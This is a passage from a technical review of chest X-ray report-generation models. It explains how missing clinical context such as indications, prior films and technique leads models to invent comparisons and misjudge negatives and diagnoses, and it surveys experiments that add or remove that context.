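Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call the underlying mismatch source-reference divergence, where the training text contains things its input can't support. One of their examples is a program that turns basketball statistics into match reports. Given a table of one game's scores, it wrote that Houston had won six of its last seven games. Sports reporters write such sentences because they follow the whole season, and the program had learned to write them without having that information.

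An image carries some of the context, which is why the formula uses p(c | x) and not p(c). A visible chest drain makes a recent procedure likely, and the look of an image often shows whether the radiographer took it at the bedside. An image-only model can use these clues and lacks only the context that leaves no trace in the image, such as the doctor's question or the appearance of last week's X-ray.

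### The floor under the training loss

Even a perfect image-only model pays a penalty. In the 30% example the best possible figure was 0.61, and further training can't bring it to zero, because radiologists really did write different reports about films that look the same. Information theory calls this remainder the conditional entropy of the report given the image, H(Y | X). If the model also receives the context, the remainder becomes H(Y | X, C), which is never larger. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

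I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

It measures how much someone who already has the image can learn about the report from the context. It is zero only if the request, the history and the earlier films do not affect what radiologists write about a given image.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state the same condition for agents that learn from a better-informed teacher. The learner cannot reach zero loss whenever the teacher responds differently to situations that look identical to the learner. For a model that sees only the image, a normal film with "rule out pneumonia" on the request and the same film without those words are such a pair.

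Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that the floor holds for a model of any size or design, since processing an input can't add information that the input lacked. Extra context can lower the floor by exactly the amount of information it adds about the output. Majumdar also separates facts that someone could supply from matters of taste that have no right answer, and radiology reports contain both. A hospital could supply the request and last week's film, but whether a radiologist writes "normal chest" or "no acute process" is partly habit, so a model with all the context would still have some error.

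The same floor appears in research on how models improve with scale. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) treats the level where the loss flattens out as an estimate of the data's entropy. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), that entropy depends only on the data, and the loss approaches it from above.

A larger archive therefore doesn't remove the error floor. With ten times as many patients, the model would estimate the 30% more precisely but still couldn't identify which cases make up that 30%. A better image encoder would help only with details on the film that the model currently misses. More images of the same patient, such as last week's film or the side view, lower the floor like any other context.

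Developers can also address the mismatch by removing from the training reports whatever the image can't support. Mammadov and colleagues similarly restrict their teacher to information that the learner could also recover. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to rewrite reports, so that "New large right pneumothorax" became "Large right pneumothorax". An image-only model can learn to write the second sentence from what the image shows. But without "new", the report no longer tells the ward whether the pneumothorax appeared overnight or has been there for a week, and the two may need different responses.

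### What the Boston archive shows

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the indication changes negative mentions in the 371,951 training reports of MIMIC-CXR. They ran CheXbert on both the indication and the report, and for each condition kept only the reports in which the radiologist had not marked it as present or possible. They then compared how often radiologists explicitly ruled the condition out when the indication named it and when it did not.

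| Condition | Ruled out when the indication names it | Ruled out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 42.7% | 9.1% |
| Pneumonia | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| Edema | 23.4% | 8.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Fracture | 14.0% | 0.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 6.2% | 5.8% |

Of the 13 conditions tested, only cardiomegaly showed no significant difference. The other differences are associations and may have other causes. For example, many patients whose indication names pneumothorax have probably had a chest procedure. The averaging argument depends only on the association. Radiologists also did not mention pneumothorax in more than half of the reports where the indication named it, possibly because a blanket phrase such as "no acute cardiopulmonary process" already covered it. So the indication explains a good deal of the variation, but far from all of it.

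Suppose one request in ten names pneumothorax and the film gives no clue which requests do. Across all films without a pneumothorax, radiologists rule it out in 0.1 × 42.7% + 0.9 × 9.1% of reports, or about 12.5%. An image-only model learns that average rate and applies it whether or not the request named pneumothorax.

| Indication | Radiologists rule it out | Image-only model rules it out | Lowest penalty without the indication | Lowest penalty with it |
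|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names pneumothorax (10%) | 42.7% | 12.5% | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Doesn't name it (90%) | 9.1% | 12.5% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All requests | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The model rules out pneumothorax less than a third as often as it should for patients whose doctors asked about it, and somewhat too often for the rest. Yet its average loss is only about 0.03 higher than that of a model given the indication. Nearly all of the shortfall is in one patient in ten, so a developer who watches only the average loss could easily miss it.

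The one-in-ten share is an assumption chosen for round numbers. In the real training set, pneumothorax appears in 19,971 indications (about 5.4%), which would put the average near 11%.

The average a model learns also depends on its training archive. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.485 negative mentions per report in MIMIC-CXR's training set and 0.255 in its official test set, where far fewer reports are normal (19.8%, against 41.3% in the training set). A model that reproduced the training average would rule out findings nearly twice as often as the radiologists who wrote the test reports. It would also apply that average, which comes from Boston patients, at hospitals whose patients differ.

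Besides negative mentions, Nguyen and colleagues list other content that the image can't supply: comparisons with earlier studies, mentions of past procedures, notes about which doctor received the result, and recommendations that depend on the patient's situation. Their keyword search found references to earlier studies in 52.6% of the training reports and recommendations in 10.5%. The first figure is rough because the keywords include everyday words such as "new", "stable" and "remain". References to earlier studies depend closely on what the radiologist had available. Bannur and colleagues found that when the comparison section of a MIMIC-CXR report lists no available comparison, the rest of the report rarely mentions an earlier study. They estimate that 40% of reports overall mention one.

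### When the model picks the likeliest sentence

A trained model produces probabilities, and its developers choose how to turn them into text. They can sample, so that a sentence with a probability of 12.5% appears in about one report in eight, or use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Kang and colleagues used greedy decoding so that others could reproduce their results exactly.

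When the only options are to write a sentence or leave it out, greedy decoding always takes the more probable one. "No pneumothorax", at 12.5%, so never appears, while a reference to an earlier study, at 52.6%, appears in every report, including those of patients who have never had an X-ray before. The indication alone might not be enough to make "No pneumothorax" appear, since 42.7% is still below half. It would take a more specific request, such as "chest drain removed this morning, pneumothorax?", to raise the probability above half.

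In practice, a model chooses among many openings for its next sentence, and probability is split among wordings of the same finding, such as "no pneumothorax" and "no evidence of pneumothorax". Each choice also affects the next. Once a model has written "compared with the prior study", the most likely continuation is a statement about change, so one early phrase can lead to a whole paragraph of comparisons with an earlier film that the model never had.

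If a model's references to earlier exams come from such split probabilities, they should appear in some reports and not others when it writes about the same film several times. The results in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) fit this prediction. The researchers estimated the model's uncertainty from how well its sampled reports agreed in meaning, then discarded the most uncertain reports. References to non-existent earlier exams were clearly less common in the remaining reports, whereas discarding reports at random made no difference.

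A model that always writes the most likely text can also make mistakes when the image contains the answer. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, tested four models that write reports from chest CT scans and found that they kept repeating a few normal-sounding templates. The models caught 19% to 30% of findings in the most common quarter of conditions and 0% to 9% in the rarest quarter. The team attributes this to small datasets, the rarity of most findings and image encoders that extract only weak signals. Their own system, which uses a separate network to detect conditions before a language model writes the report, caught about 63% of the rare findings and 62% of the common ones. It received only basic facts about the patient, such as age and sex, so missing context can't be the main reason the other models missed so many findings.

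A habit of writing negatives can also lead a model to deny findings that are visible on a CT scan. In one set of chest CT reports, 71% of the statements are negative (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*). Earlier models made 33 to 64 false negations per 100 reports on this set, ruling out findings the radiologist had reported. Li and colleagues built a system that decides, before writing, whether to report each finding as present, report it as absent or leave it out. It writes a negative only when the expected benefit outweighs the risk of denying a finding that is present.

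This should reduce false negations, and Li and colleagues' system made the fewest among the systems they compared. It helps less with choosing which negatives to include. Li and colleagues say that radiologists state an absence when it answers the clinical question, but their system uses only the scan to estimate how likely a radiologist was to mention each one. That estimate is again an average over all the questions doctors asked.

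### One shadow, two diagnoses

Context affects the diagnosis as well as the choice of sentences, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a hazy shadow at the base of the lung is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. This figure, the likelihood ratio, is all that the shadow contributes to the diagnosis. The rest is the prior, which is the chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the film. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, with chances written as odds:

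odds after the film = odds before the film × likelihood ratio

| Patient | Chance before the film | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fever or cough, film before a routine operation | 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Fever and cough for three days | 40% | 0.67 | 2.0 | 67% |

A radiologist might reasonably write "probably atelectasis" about the first patient and "consistent with pneumonia" about the second, even though their films look the same.

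An image-only model has to give both patients the same probability of pneumonia. If four in five patients are like the first and one in five is like the second, the average prior is 12%, and the shadow raises it to 29%. That figure is correct for the group as a whole, but it is about twice what it should be for the patient before surgery and less than half of what it should be for the patient with the fever. At 29%, the model would naturally write "may represent pneumonia" for every patient.

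The example assumes that the shadow has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, which may not be true, since a patient with heart failure has other reasons for a hazy lung base. Some would prefer to keep the prior out of the report to avoid counting the fever twice, but the radiologists who wrote the archived impressions did take the history into account, so a model learns to copy impressions that reflect it.

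This problem affects the findings section less. "Hazy opacity at the right lung base" is a fair description of either patient's film. Bannur and colleagues provide some evidence of the divide between description and diagnosis, from work done for another purpose. They used GPT-4 to break the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR into single statements about what is visible and to drop clinical interpretation. This kept about 96% of the mentions of cardiomegaly and 91% of those of atelectasis, but only 3.4% of those of pneumonia, because radiologists mostly present pneumonia as an explanation of something else on the film. The findings still need context for words such as "larger", for judging heart size and for deciding which absent abnormalities to mention. Broadly, the findings depend more on earlier films and technique, while the impression depends more on the indication and history.

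### The errors that result

Take again the feverish man with the chest drain, whose only new image is a bedside film. The report lines below are invented.

"Opacity at the right lung base, unchanged from prior" is an invented comparison if the model had no earlier film. It is also dangerous here, because it suggests the opacity is old when his doctor suspects a new infection. Kang and colleagues show where such phrases come from with a reference report that describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" in a patient who had just had fluid drained from his chest. If averaging explains the error, a model trained on the current image alone should write comparisons about as often as radiologists do. Bannur and colleagues found this, with a rate close to the 75% they measured in the archive's findings sections. Removing such sentences from the training reports also helps, and it cut references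 to unseen earlier reports by 99.8% in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023).

A model can invent a view in the same way. "PA and lateral views of the chest show mild cardiomegaly" describes an examination that the man was too ill to have. It implies that someone checked the lateral view, which can reveal small effusions hidden behind the diaphragm. It also makes the heart measurement look more reliable than a bedside film allows. A model may be able to recognize a bedside film, but the film doesn't show whether the radiographer also took a lateral view.

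A report can omit a relevant negative finding or include an irrelevant one. "Right chest drain in place. Opacity at the right lung base." leaves out pneumothorax, which the surgeon will want to know about in a patient with a drain. "No displaced rib fracture" is true but doesn't help anyone treating a patient's fever. Li and colleagues cite a clinical ranking of report errors that rates an omitted negative as low risk and a false negation as high risk. By that ranking, the greater harm comes from writing "no pneumothorax" out of habit when the patient has one.

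The patient's doctor asked about pneumonia, so "Impression: right chest drain in satisfactory position" doesn't answer the question, even if it is correct. Prompts for language models now often address this problem. One in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) tells the model to answer the question in the indication first, and to mention normal findings only if they are relevant to it. The model can follow this instruction only if it receives an indication, which the prompt supplies along with the findings.

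"Right basal opacity, which may represent atelectasis, aspiration or pneumonia in the appropriate clinical context" is an overly vague impression. Radiologists also write this, and it can be the most honest thing to say when the request is blank. It leaves the referring doctor to apply the history. It becomes an error when the request includes a history that makes one explanation much more likely than the others, as fever and cough do for pneumonia here.

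If a woman had abdominal surgery two days ago, a report of "Free air under the right hemidiaphragm, concerning for bowel perforation" would alarm the ward over an ordinary finding, since air often stays in the abdomen for days after an operation. Nguyen and colleagues found mentions of past procedures in 1.2% of the training reports, but they searched only for the word "status", as in "status post" (radiologists' shorthand for "after"), so the true share is probably higher. An image-only model could also make the opposite error. If most patients in the archive with free air had just had surgery, the model would learn to write "free air, likely postoperative", even for a man who had walked into the emergency department with a perforated ulcer.

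## Experiments that add the indication and history to report-writing models

If a report-writing model makes mistakes because it lacks information the radiologist had, giving it the indication or history should prevent some of them. Researchers test this with ablations, experiments that remove one input and measure the change. In a training-time ablation, they train a second model without the input and compare the two to measure how much a developer would gain by supplying it. In a test-time ablation, they withhold the input from a single trained model. This measures how much that particular model depends on the input, which may be a different amount.

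### The first models to use the indication

Nguyen and colleagues followed their analysis of negative mentions by building two systems that use the indication. Both start with an image classifier that lists the conditions it detects in the X-ray. The simpler system copies a training report with the same list of conditions, then adds a negative sentence for each condition that the indication names and the classifier did not detect. For the other system, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a general language model, on 18,264 impressions. The language model writes the impression from the indication and the classifier's list, without receiving the image.

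The team trained three versions of the LLaMA system to separate the effect of the indication from the effect of cleaning the training reports. Cleaning removed content that could not have come from the image or the indication.

| Training reports | Indication | F1, conditions present | F1, conditions ruled out | Reports with content the model could not infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | No | 0.417 | 0.065 | 12.8% |
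| Cleaned | Yes | 0.427 | 0.099 | 18.5% |
| Original | Yes | 0.404 | 0.096 | 32.2% |

Each F1 score covers five common conditions. The indication raised the score for conditions present by only one point, as expected, because the classifier already supplies those conditions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model sometimes leaves out a condition on its list, and that including the condition in the indication as well makes this less likely. The score for conditions ruled out rose by half, as the analysis of negative mentions would predict, but stayed very low. One reason is that the evaluation reports contain only about half as many negative mentions as the training reports, so the model had few to match.

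Adding the indication also led the model to include more content that it could not infer. Most of the increase was in references to earlier studies, which rose from 7.2% to 13.0% of reports, while recommendations became slightly less common. The team attributes the increase to the model learning to copy mentions of earlier scans and procedures, which often appear in indications.

Their examples include both accurate copying and invention. One indication noted that a doctor had pulled a pigtail catheter (a thin chest drain) the day before, and the model reported the removal of the left pigtail chest tube, although the indication did not give the side. Another indication was to check for "interval changes", and the model wrote that the patient's lung opacities had worsened and were greater on the right. The model had no images, so it must have invented both details. The team counted this content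 by keyword search, which does not distinguish an accurate "removal" from an invented "worsening", so the rise from 12.8% to 18.5% overstates the number of new errors by an unknown amount.

Both effects were larger when the indication named a specific condition. On the 87 reports in the official test set whose indications name pneumothorax, the LLaMA system's F1 for conditions ruled out was 0.268, against 0.127 on the whole test set. Content it could not infer appeared in 28.7% of its reports for these cases, against 15.8% overall. Patients with a known pneumothorax have repeated X-rays, so their indications probably mention earlier films more often than most.

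Microsoft's first chest X-ray reporting model, the predecessor of MAIRA-2, also took the indication as input. Hyland, Bannur and colleagues (2023), in *MAIRA-1*, trained it to write the findings section from one frontal film, plus the indication if the report had one. They did not retrain it without the indication. Instead, they split the test images into 1,414 whose reports had an indication and 1,047 whose reports did not:

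| Measure | With an indication | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 32.7 | 23.6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 27.8 | 19.2 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 observations, micro average | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 conditions, macro average | 46.8 | 47.3 |

Hyland and colleagues attribute the large differences in the first two rows to the indication. However, the two columns describe different patients, and the model named the conditions present about equally well in both groups. The indication could still have helped the model choose which negative findings to mention and how to word the report, which affects RadGraph and ROUGE-L but not this form of CheXbert F1. Or the radiologists who left out the indication may have written findings that are harder to match word for word. This comparison isn't enough to separate these explanations.

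### Retraining with one source at a time

Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test with data from the same Boston hospital. In *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, they linked chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR to the emergency department records of the same visits, which gave them 76,398 examinations for training and 958 for testing. Their model writes both the findings and the impression. They trained it ten times on each combination of inputs and averaged the results, so any difference is less likely to come from a lucky training run.

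| Input | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 30.10 | 24.54 | 35.16 |
| Images and indication | 32.78 | 25.01 | 35.88 |
| Images and history | 31.66 | 24.88 | 35.76 |
| Images and triage record | 31.33 | 24.59 | 35.78 |
| Images and list of regular medicines | 32.05 | 25.10 | 36.32 |
| Images and all four | 32.49 | 25.52 | 36.26 |

The triage record holds the vital signs and main complaint that staff note when the patient arrives. CheXbert F1 here is the macro average over all 14 observations. Adding the indication raised CheXbert F1 by 2.7 points, more than any other single source. It raised the other two scores by less than a point each. The team did not run significance tests on CheXbert F1.

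History appears to help less than the indication, with a gain of 1.6 points against 2.7, but only 34% of the examinations had a history section, while about 66% had an indication section. The gain per patient with the relevant section is about the same. Only one examination had both sections, so the two headings seem to be used interchangeably for the same kind of information in this archive. This also weakens the MAIRA-1 comparison, since some of its patients "without an indication" probably had the reason for the scan under another heading.

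Combining the sources added little. With all four, CheXbert F1 was slightly lower than with the indication alone, and the other two scores were only slightly higher. Removing any one source from the combined model made no significant difference, and CheXbert F1 was 32.92 without the indication. The sources overlap, which probably explains these results. A main complaint of shortness of breath repeats much of what the indication contains, and furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, suggests heart failure even when the diagnosis isn't recorded. Clinical information clearly helped this model, but it could come from any of several sources.

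### Context in training, in testing, or in both

Kang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They started from the structured reports Delbrouck and colleagues had made from the two public archives, and added the clinical context to each one. Their dataset, C-SRRG, has 184,542 examples for writing the findings and 409,927 for writing the impression. An example can include several views, the indication, the technique, the comparison section and earlier studies with their reports. No patient appears in both the training and the test data. The main test sets contain 1,459 findings sections from 274 patients and 2,219 impressions from 423 patients. Radiologists reviewed two smaller test sets, one of 233 reports and one of 231.

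The team fine-tuned three medical vision-language models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one version of each model with a single image as input and another with all the context, including up to two of the most recent earlier studies. The table gives F1-SRR-BERT on the main test sets.

| Model | Findings, image only | Findings, with context | Impression, image only | Impression, with context |
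|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-3B | 41.70 | 43.07 | 54.27 | 55.07 |
| MedGemma-4B | 40.19 | 43.43 | 52.69 | 57.12 |
| Lingshu-7B | 38.65 | 43.63 | 49.33 | 57.01 |

Context improved all three models on both tasks. Kang and colleagues conclude that context becomes more important as models grow, because the largest model gained the most. The evidence for this is thin, because the models also differ in developer and earlier training. With context, all three scored between 43 and 44 on findings, and Lingshu-7B gained the most because it had the lowest score without context.

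The "context" in this table includes extra images and earlier reports, so most of these gains can't be credited to the indication. The exception is CheXagent-3B's impressions, where the table shows the result of training with the indication as the only context. The team had first trained that model with all the context, but it stopped following the report format and often wrote a single word, such as "Pneumonia". Its score fell from 54.27 to 45.99. What it wrote was more often right (precision rose from 57% to 67%), but it left out much more (recall fell from 59% to 41%).

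That model is therefore the study's only test of adding the indication alone during training. The indication raised the score by 0.80 on the main test set and 3.12 on the radiologist-reviewed set, but lowered it by 0.06 on the validation set, which developers use to check a model during training. The gain is probably real but small, though the study gives no confidence intervals to confirm this.

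The team also varied whether MedGemma-4B had context during training, during testing, or both:

| Context in training | Context in testing | Findings | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40.19 | 52.69 |
| Yes | No | 40.64 | 51.64 |
| No | Yes | 40.44 | 52.59 |
| Yes | Yes | 43.43 | 57.12 |

Giving the model context during both training and report generation raised the findings score by 3.24 points, compared with the 0.70 points (0.45 + 0.25) expected if the effects of context in each phase simply added up. For impressions, context in only one phase slightly lowered the score, while context in both raised it by 4.43 points. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on the model having context in both phases.

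Finally, the team added the inputs to MedGemma-4B one at a time:

| Input | Findings | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 40.64 | 51.64 |
| All views | 41.92 | 53.36 |
| + indication | 41.98 | 55.00 |
| + technique | 43.15 | 55.88 |
| + comparison and earlier studies | 43.43 | 57.12 |

The five rows are almost certainly test-time ablations of a single model trained with full context, although they look like five models, each trained with one more input. On every test set and for both tasks, the first row is identical to the scores of the model trained with full context and tested without it. The last row is identical to the scores of the same model tested with full context. The rows therefore measure how much that model uses each input. The order matters because an input added late can contribute only what the earlier ones did not already supply.

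With that caveat, the indication had almost no effect on findings, adding 0.06 points on the main test set and 0.40 on the reviewed set, and subtracting 0.95 on the validation set. For impressions, it added 1.64, 0.61 and 1.78 points on the same three sets. This would be expected if the findings mostly describe the image while the impression answers the question on the request. However, the impression figures may slightly overstate the benefit of the added inputs. The context-trained model with one view scored 51.64, about a point below the model that had never had context, so the first point of the gain only recovers what the model lost when the team withheld its usual inputs.

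### Adding the text to a model that never trained on it

Developers could avoid retraining by adding the indication to an existing model's prompt. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, tried this with LLaVA-Med, a vision-language model that answers questions about medical images. They asked it to describe chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and added one section of the original report to the end of the prompt.

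| Text added to the prompt | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.59 | 38.19 | 43.91 |
| Indication | 7.01 | 36.05 | 43.31 |
| History | 7.53 | 37.38 | 43.74 |
| Technique | 7.35 | 37.41 | 43.78 |
| Comparison | 5.88 | 30.07 | 35.10 |
| All four | 5.80 | 35.53 | 41.92 |

RaTEScore measures whether the two reports agree on medical terms such as body parts and diagnoses. Every addition lowered all three scores. The history lowered them very little, the indication somewhat more, and the comparison section the most, probably because it mentions earlier films that the model did not have. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models are overly sensitive to clinical text and that the sections of a real report are not always reliable guidance. Their method leaves the sections out and guides the model with a separate classifier's predictions from the image.

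The result reflects LLaVA-Med's limits more than the value of indications. Its RadGraph F1 of 7.59 is very low (MAIRA-1 scored 24.3 on the findings sections of the same archive), and Hyland and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med could not write a meaningful radiology report without further training. A model that can hardly use the image has little to combine with the text. MedGemma-4B is a fairer test of the same shortcut, adding context only at the end, because Kang and colleagues had already trained it to write reports from images. Its scores hardly changed (40.19 to 40.44 for findings, 52.69 to 52.59 for impressions).

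The shortcut fails because of how models learn. Suppose an indication reads "chest drain removed, pneumothorax?" and the radiologist's report includes "no pneumothorax". A model trained with the indication can reduce its training loss by making that sentence more likely whenever the request asks about pneumothorax. Over thousands of reports, it also learns how much to raise that likelihood, since radiologists often leave the sentence out even when the indication names pneumothorax. Because the model also receives the image, it can learn to write "small apical pneumothorax" in response to the same question when the film shows one.

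A model trained on images alone has not learned how to use the indication or weigh it against the image. As with language models generally, a word in its prompt tends to become more likely in its output. An indication that mentions "pneumothorax" therefore makes the word more likely to appear in the report, but doesn't settle whether the report should confirm the finding or rule it out.

The reverse case, training with context and testing without it, is less damaging. Many training studies lack an earlier film or an indication, so the model learns to write without them. MedGemma-4B scored about the same on findings as a model that never had context, and about a point lower on impressions. It also wrote fewer invented comparisons when tested without context. A hospital that installs such a model but can't give it the indication would lose most of the benefit, though it would probably do little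 worse than with an image-only model.

### Which conditions gain and which lose

In the LLaVA-Med experiment, scores rose for some conditions and fell for others, which an average over conditions can hide. The table gives CheXbert F1 for five conditions. For comparison, the last column gives the F1 a program would get by naming the condition in every report, calculated from how common each condition is in Hyland and colleagues' test images, which come from the same archive. If a share *p* of patients has the condition, precision is *p*, recall is 1 and F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

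| Condition | No added text | Indication | History | All four sections | Naming it every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 43.1 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 22.2 | 43.7 |
| Cardiomegaly | 7.5 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.5 | 53.7 |
| Consolidation | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Edema | 11.6 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 19.2 | 30.1 |
| Pleural effusion | 54.2 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 43.2 | 50.6 |

Adding the indication nearly doubled the score for cardiomegaly but lowered the scores for pleural effusion and atelectasis by about six points each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text helps the model recall cardiomegaly because the condition often accompanies other diseases and appears in patients' histories. They think effusion and atelectasis depend on subtle visual signs that the model misses when it focuses on the text.

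The last column suggests a simpler explanation. Without any added text, LLaVA-Med scored about as well on atelectasis and effusion as a program that names them in every report, but far worse on cardiomegaly than a program that always names it. It may therefore have been writing effusion and atelectasis into most reports and cardiomegaly into very few, largely regardless of the film. If so, the indication could have produced the gains just by changing how often the model mentioned each finding. Naming cardiomegaly in a random 4% of reports would give an F1 of about 7, and naming it in a random 9% would give about 14. The gain for cardiomegaly could come entirely from a few more mentions, without the model recognising large hearts any better.

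Models trained with clinical information benefit more broadly. Nicolson and colleagues compared their image-only model with one that also received the indication, history, triage record and medicines. CheXbert F1 was higher with the extra information for 11 of the 14 labels. They also calculated the change in GREEN score for each examination and grouped the examinations by label. Total gains exceeded total losses for 10 of the 14 labels.

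These counts may not reflect better reporting of the conditions themselves. GREEN scores the whole report, so a gain among patients with edema may come from a better description of a feeding tube. Some groups are also very small: 5 examinations with pneumothorax, 10 with consolidation and 15 with fracture. Because the comparison adds four sources at once, it can't show what the indication contributed to any one condition.

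For examinations labelled "no finding", however, the total losses (7.72) exceeded the total gains (6.85). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra information leads the model to report disease that isn't there. The margin is narrow, but it is what we would expect if the model used the history sensibly but relied on it slightly too much. Someone who comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath is more likely than average to have fluid in the lungs, but many such people have clear films.

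The team closely examined eight reports chosen from those that the extra information had helped or harmed most, so these cases show possible effects but not how common they are.

In one case, a woman had a history of pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) and worsening breathlessness. The model given her history reported increased interstitial markings, the fine lines that scarring produces, as the radiologist had. The image-only model wrote "mild pulmonary edema".

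In another case, the patient was short of breath and wheezing, had high blood pressure and took furosemide. The radiologist described a normal heart and no acute disease. The image-only model correctly found nothing acute, but the model with the extra information reported an enlarged heart and mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels. Several items in the record fitted heart trouble, but others, such as the wheezing and the inhalers on the medicine list, fitted a lung disease at least as well.

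The information did not always influence the model's report. In one case, the indication mentioned an infiltrate in the right lower lobe and the triage record listed pneumonia as the complaint, but the model missed the opacity that the radiologist reported there. Nicolson and colleagues think that more training data and a larger language model would help the system weigh the text against the image. Their decoder, which writes the report, has only six layers.

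In Kang and colleagues' results, the gains also varied by body region. With full context, MedGemma-4B's score on the validation set rose from 41.7 to 52.8 for the pleura, from 45.7 to 55.7 for the lungs and airways, and from 25.6 to 42.3 for the bones and chest wall. It barely changed for the heart (69.0 to 70.5) and fell for the mediastinum, the central part of the chest (37.0 to 33.4). The added inputs included side views, which can reveal small effusions, so the gain for the pleura probably came more from the extra images than from the indication.

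By 2026, some researchers were treating the indication as a standard input. ARIVE, the system in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, receives the indication along with the previous film and report, as do the six models it is compared with. Its main ablations remove reasoning steps and training rewards but keep the indication, so they don't measure what the indication adds.

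One of its examples does show two models using the same indication very differently. The indication mentioned an aspiration event, in which food or fluid enters the airway. The radiologist described an unchanged patch at the base of the left lung, probably long-standing atelectasis. Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, reported that the patch had grown significantly and, citing the indication, listed aspiration pneumonia as a leading possibility. ARIVE, which had trained on archived reports together with their indications, described an unchanged opacity that was likely atelectasis. This is a single case that ARIVE's developers selected, and the two models differ in many ways besides their training on indications. Still, Qwen3.5's reasoning would have been sound only if the patch had been new, and it had the earlier film and report to check.

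## Experiments that remove technique, comparison and earlier studies

Missing earlier studies lead to invented comparisons in generated reports, and missing information about how the radiographer took the images leads to invented views. Researchers addressed the comparisons first, by editing the training reports.

### Deleting comparisons from the training reports

In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "prior" and "again", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. They built two tools to remove these comparisons, using 103 reports that they had edited by hand. One flagged sentences that mention an earlier study and had GPT-3 rewrite them. The other, GILBERT, labelled each word "keep" or "remove". GILBERT matched the hand edits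 much better (F1 of 0.84 against 0.56) and cost less, so they ran it on 226,759 reports. This cut the number of keywords by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Some of the remaining keywords didn't refer to an earlier study, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

The team then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that builds an impression by picking existing reports or sentences that best match the image. They scored it on test reports from which a radiologist and two medical students had removed the comparisons. The gains were tiny, with the best BERTScore rising from 0.2292 to 0.2351 and the best RadGraph F1 from 0.1083 to 0.1112. The abstract calls the BERTScore gain a 2.57% absolute improvement, but it is a relative one. The 68% figure applies to the training reports, so it doesn't show how many comparisons the retrained system still invented.

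Deleting true comparisons removes clinical information. One report in the archive described large effusions on both sides "but decreased since previous". The edited version keeps the large effusions but omits the decrease. "Heart size is stable" is harder to edit because it doesn't give the size. The people who edited the test set had to replace such sentences with a description of the heart, while GILBERT could only delete words and sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." A model trained on these reports also has no examples of comparisons to learn from, so it can't make one when a hospital supplies the earlier film.

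### Training a model to prefer reports without comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, started from a finished model instead of cleaning its whole training archive. They took 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports that mention a comparison and had GPT-4 go through them line by line. It kept lines without comparisons, rewrote mixed ones ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and dropped lines like "Heart size is stable". About 11% of the lines fell into this last group. Each original report and its edited version then formed a pair, and the training taught the model to prefer the edited one:

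loss = −ln σ(β × [gain for edited report − gain for original report])

The gain is a report's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability before this training. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β was 0.1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the original report to the edited one.

The original and edited reports share most of their lines, and the standard loss penalises those lines in the original report along with the comparisons. The team therefore also tried giving the shared lines half weight or no weight. As a baseline, they gave the model ordinary further training on the edited reports. A radiologist or trainee checked 33 cases without knowing which model had written each report.

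| Further training | Lines per report citing an earlier exam | Reports citing one | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Reports with a major error (33 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 1.39 | 64% |
| Ordinary, on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 1.01 | 61% |
| Preference, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 1.34 | 64% |
| Preference, shared lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 1.42 | 85% |
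| Preference, shared lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 1.36 | 70% |

Preference training reduced the number of lines that cite an earlier exam by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version with the largest reduction also made the most major errors, which appeared in about 28 of 33 reports, compared with 21 for the starting model. The sample is small, but that version's RadCliQ score also worsened slightly. The version that weighted all lines equally seems to be the better compromise.

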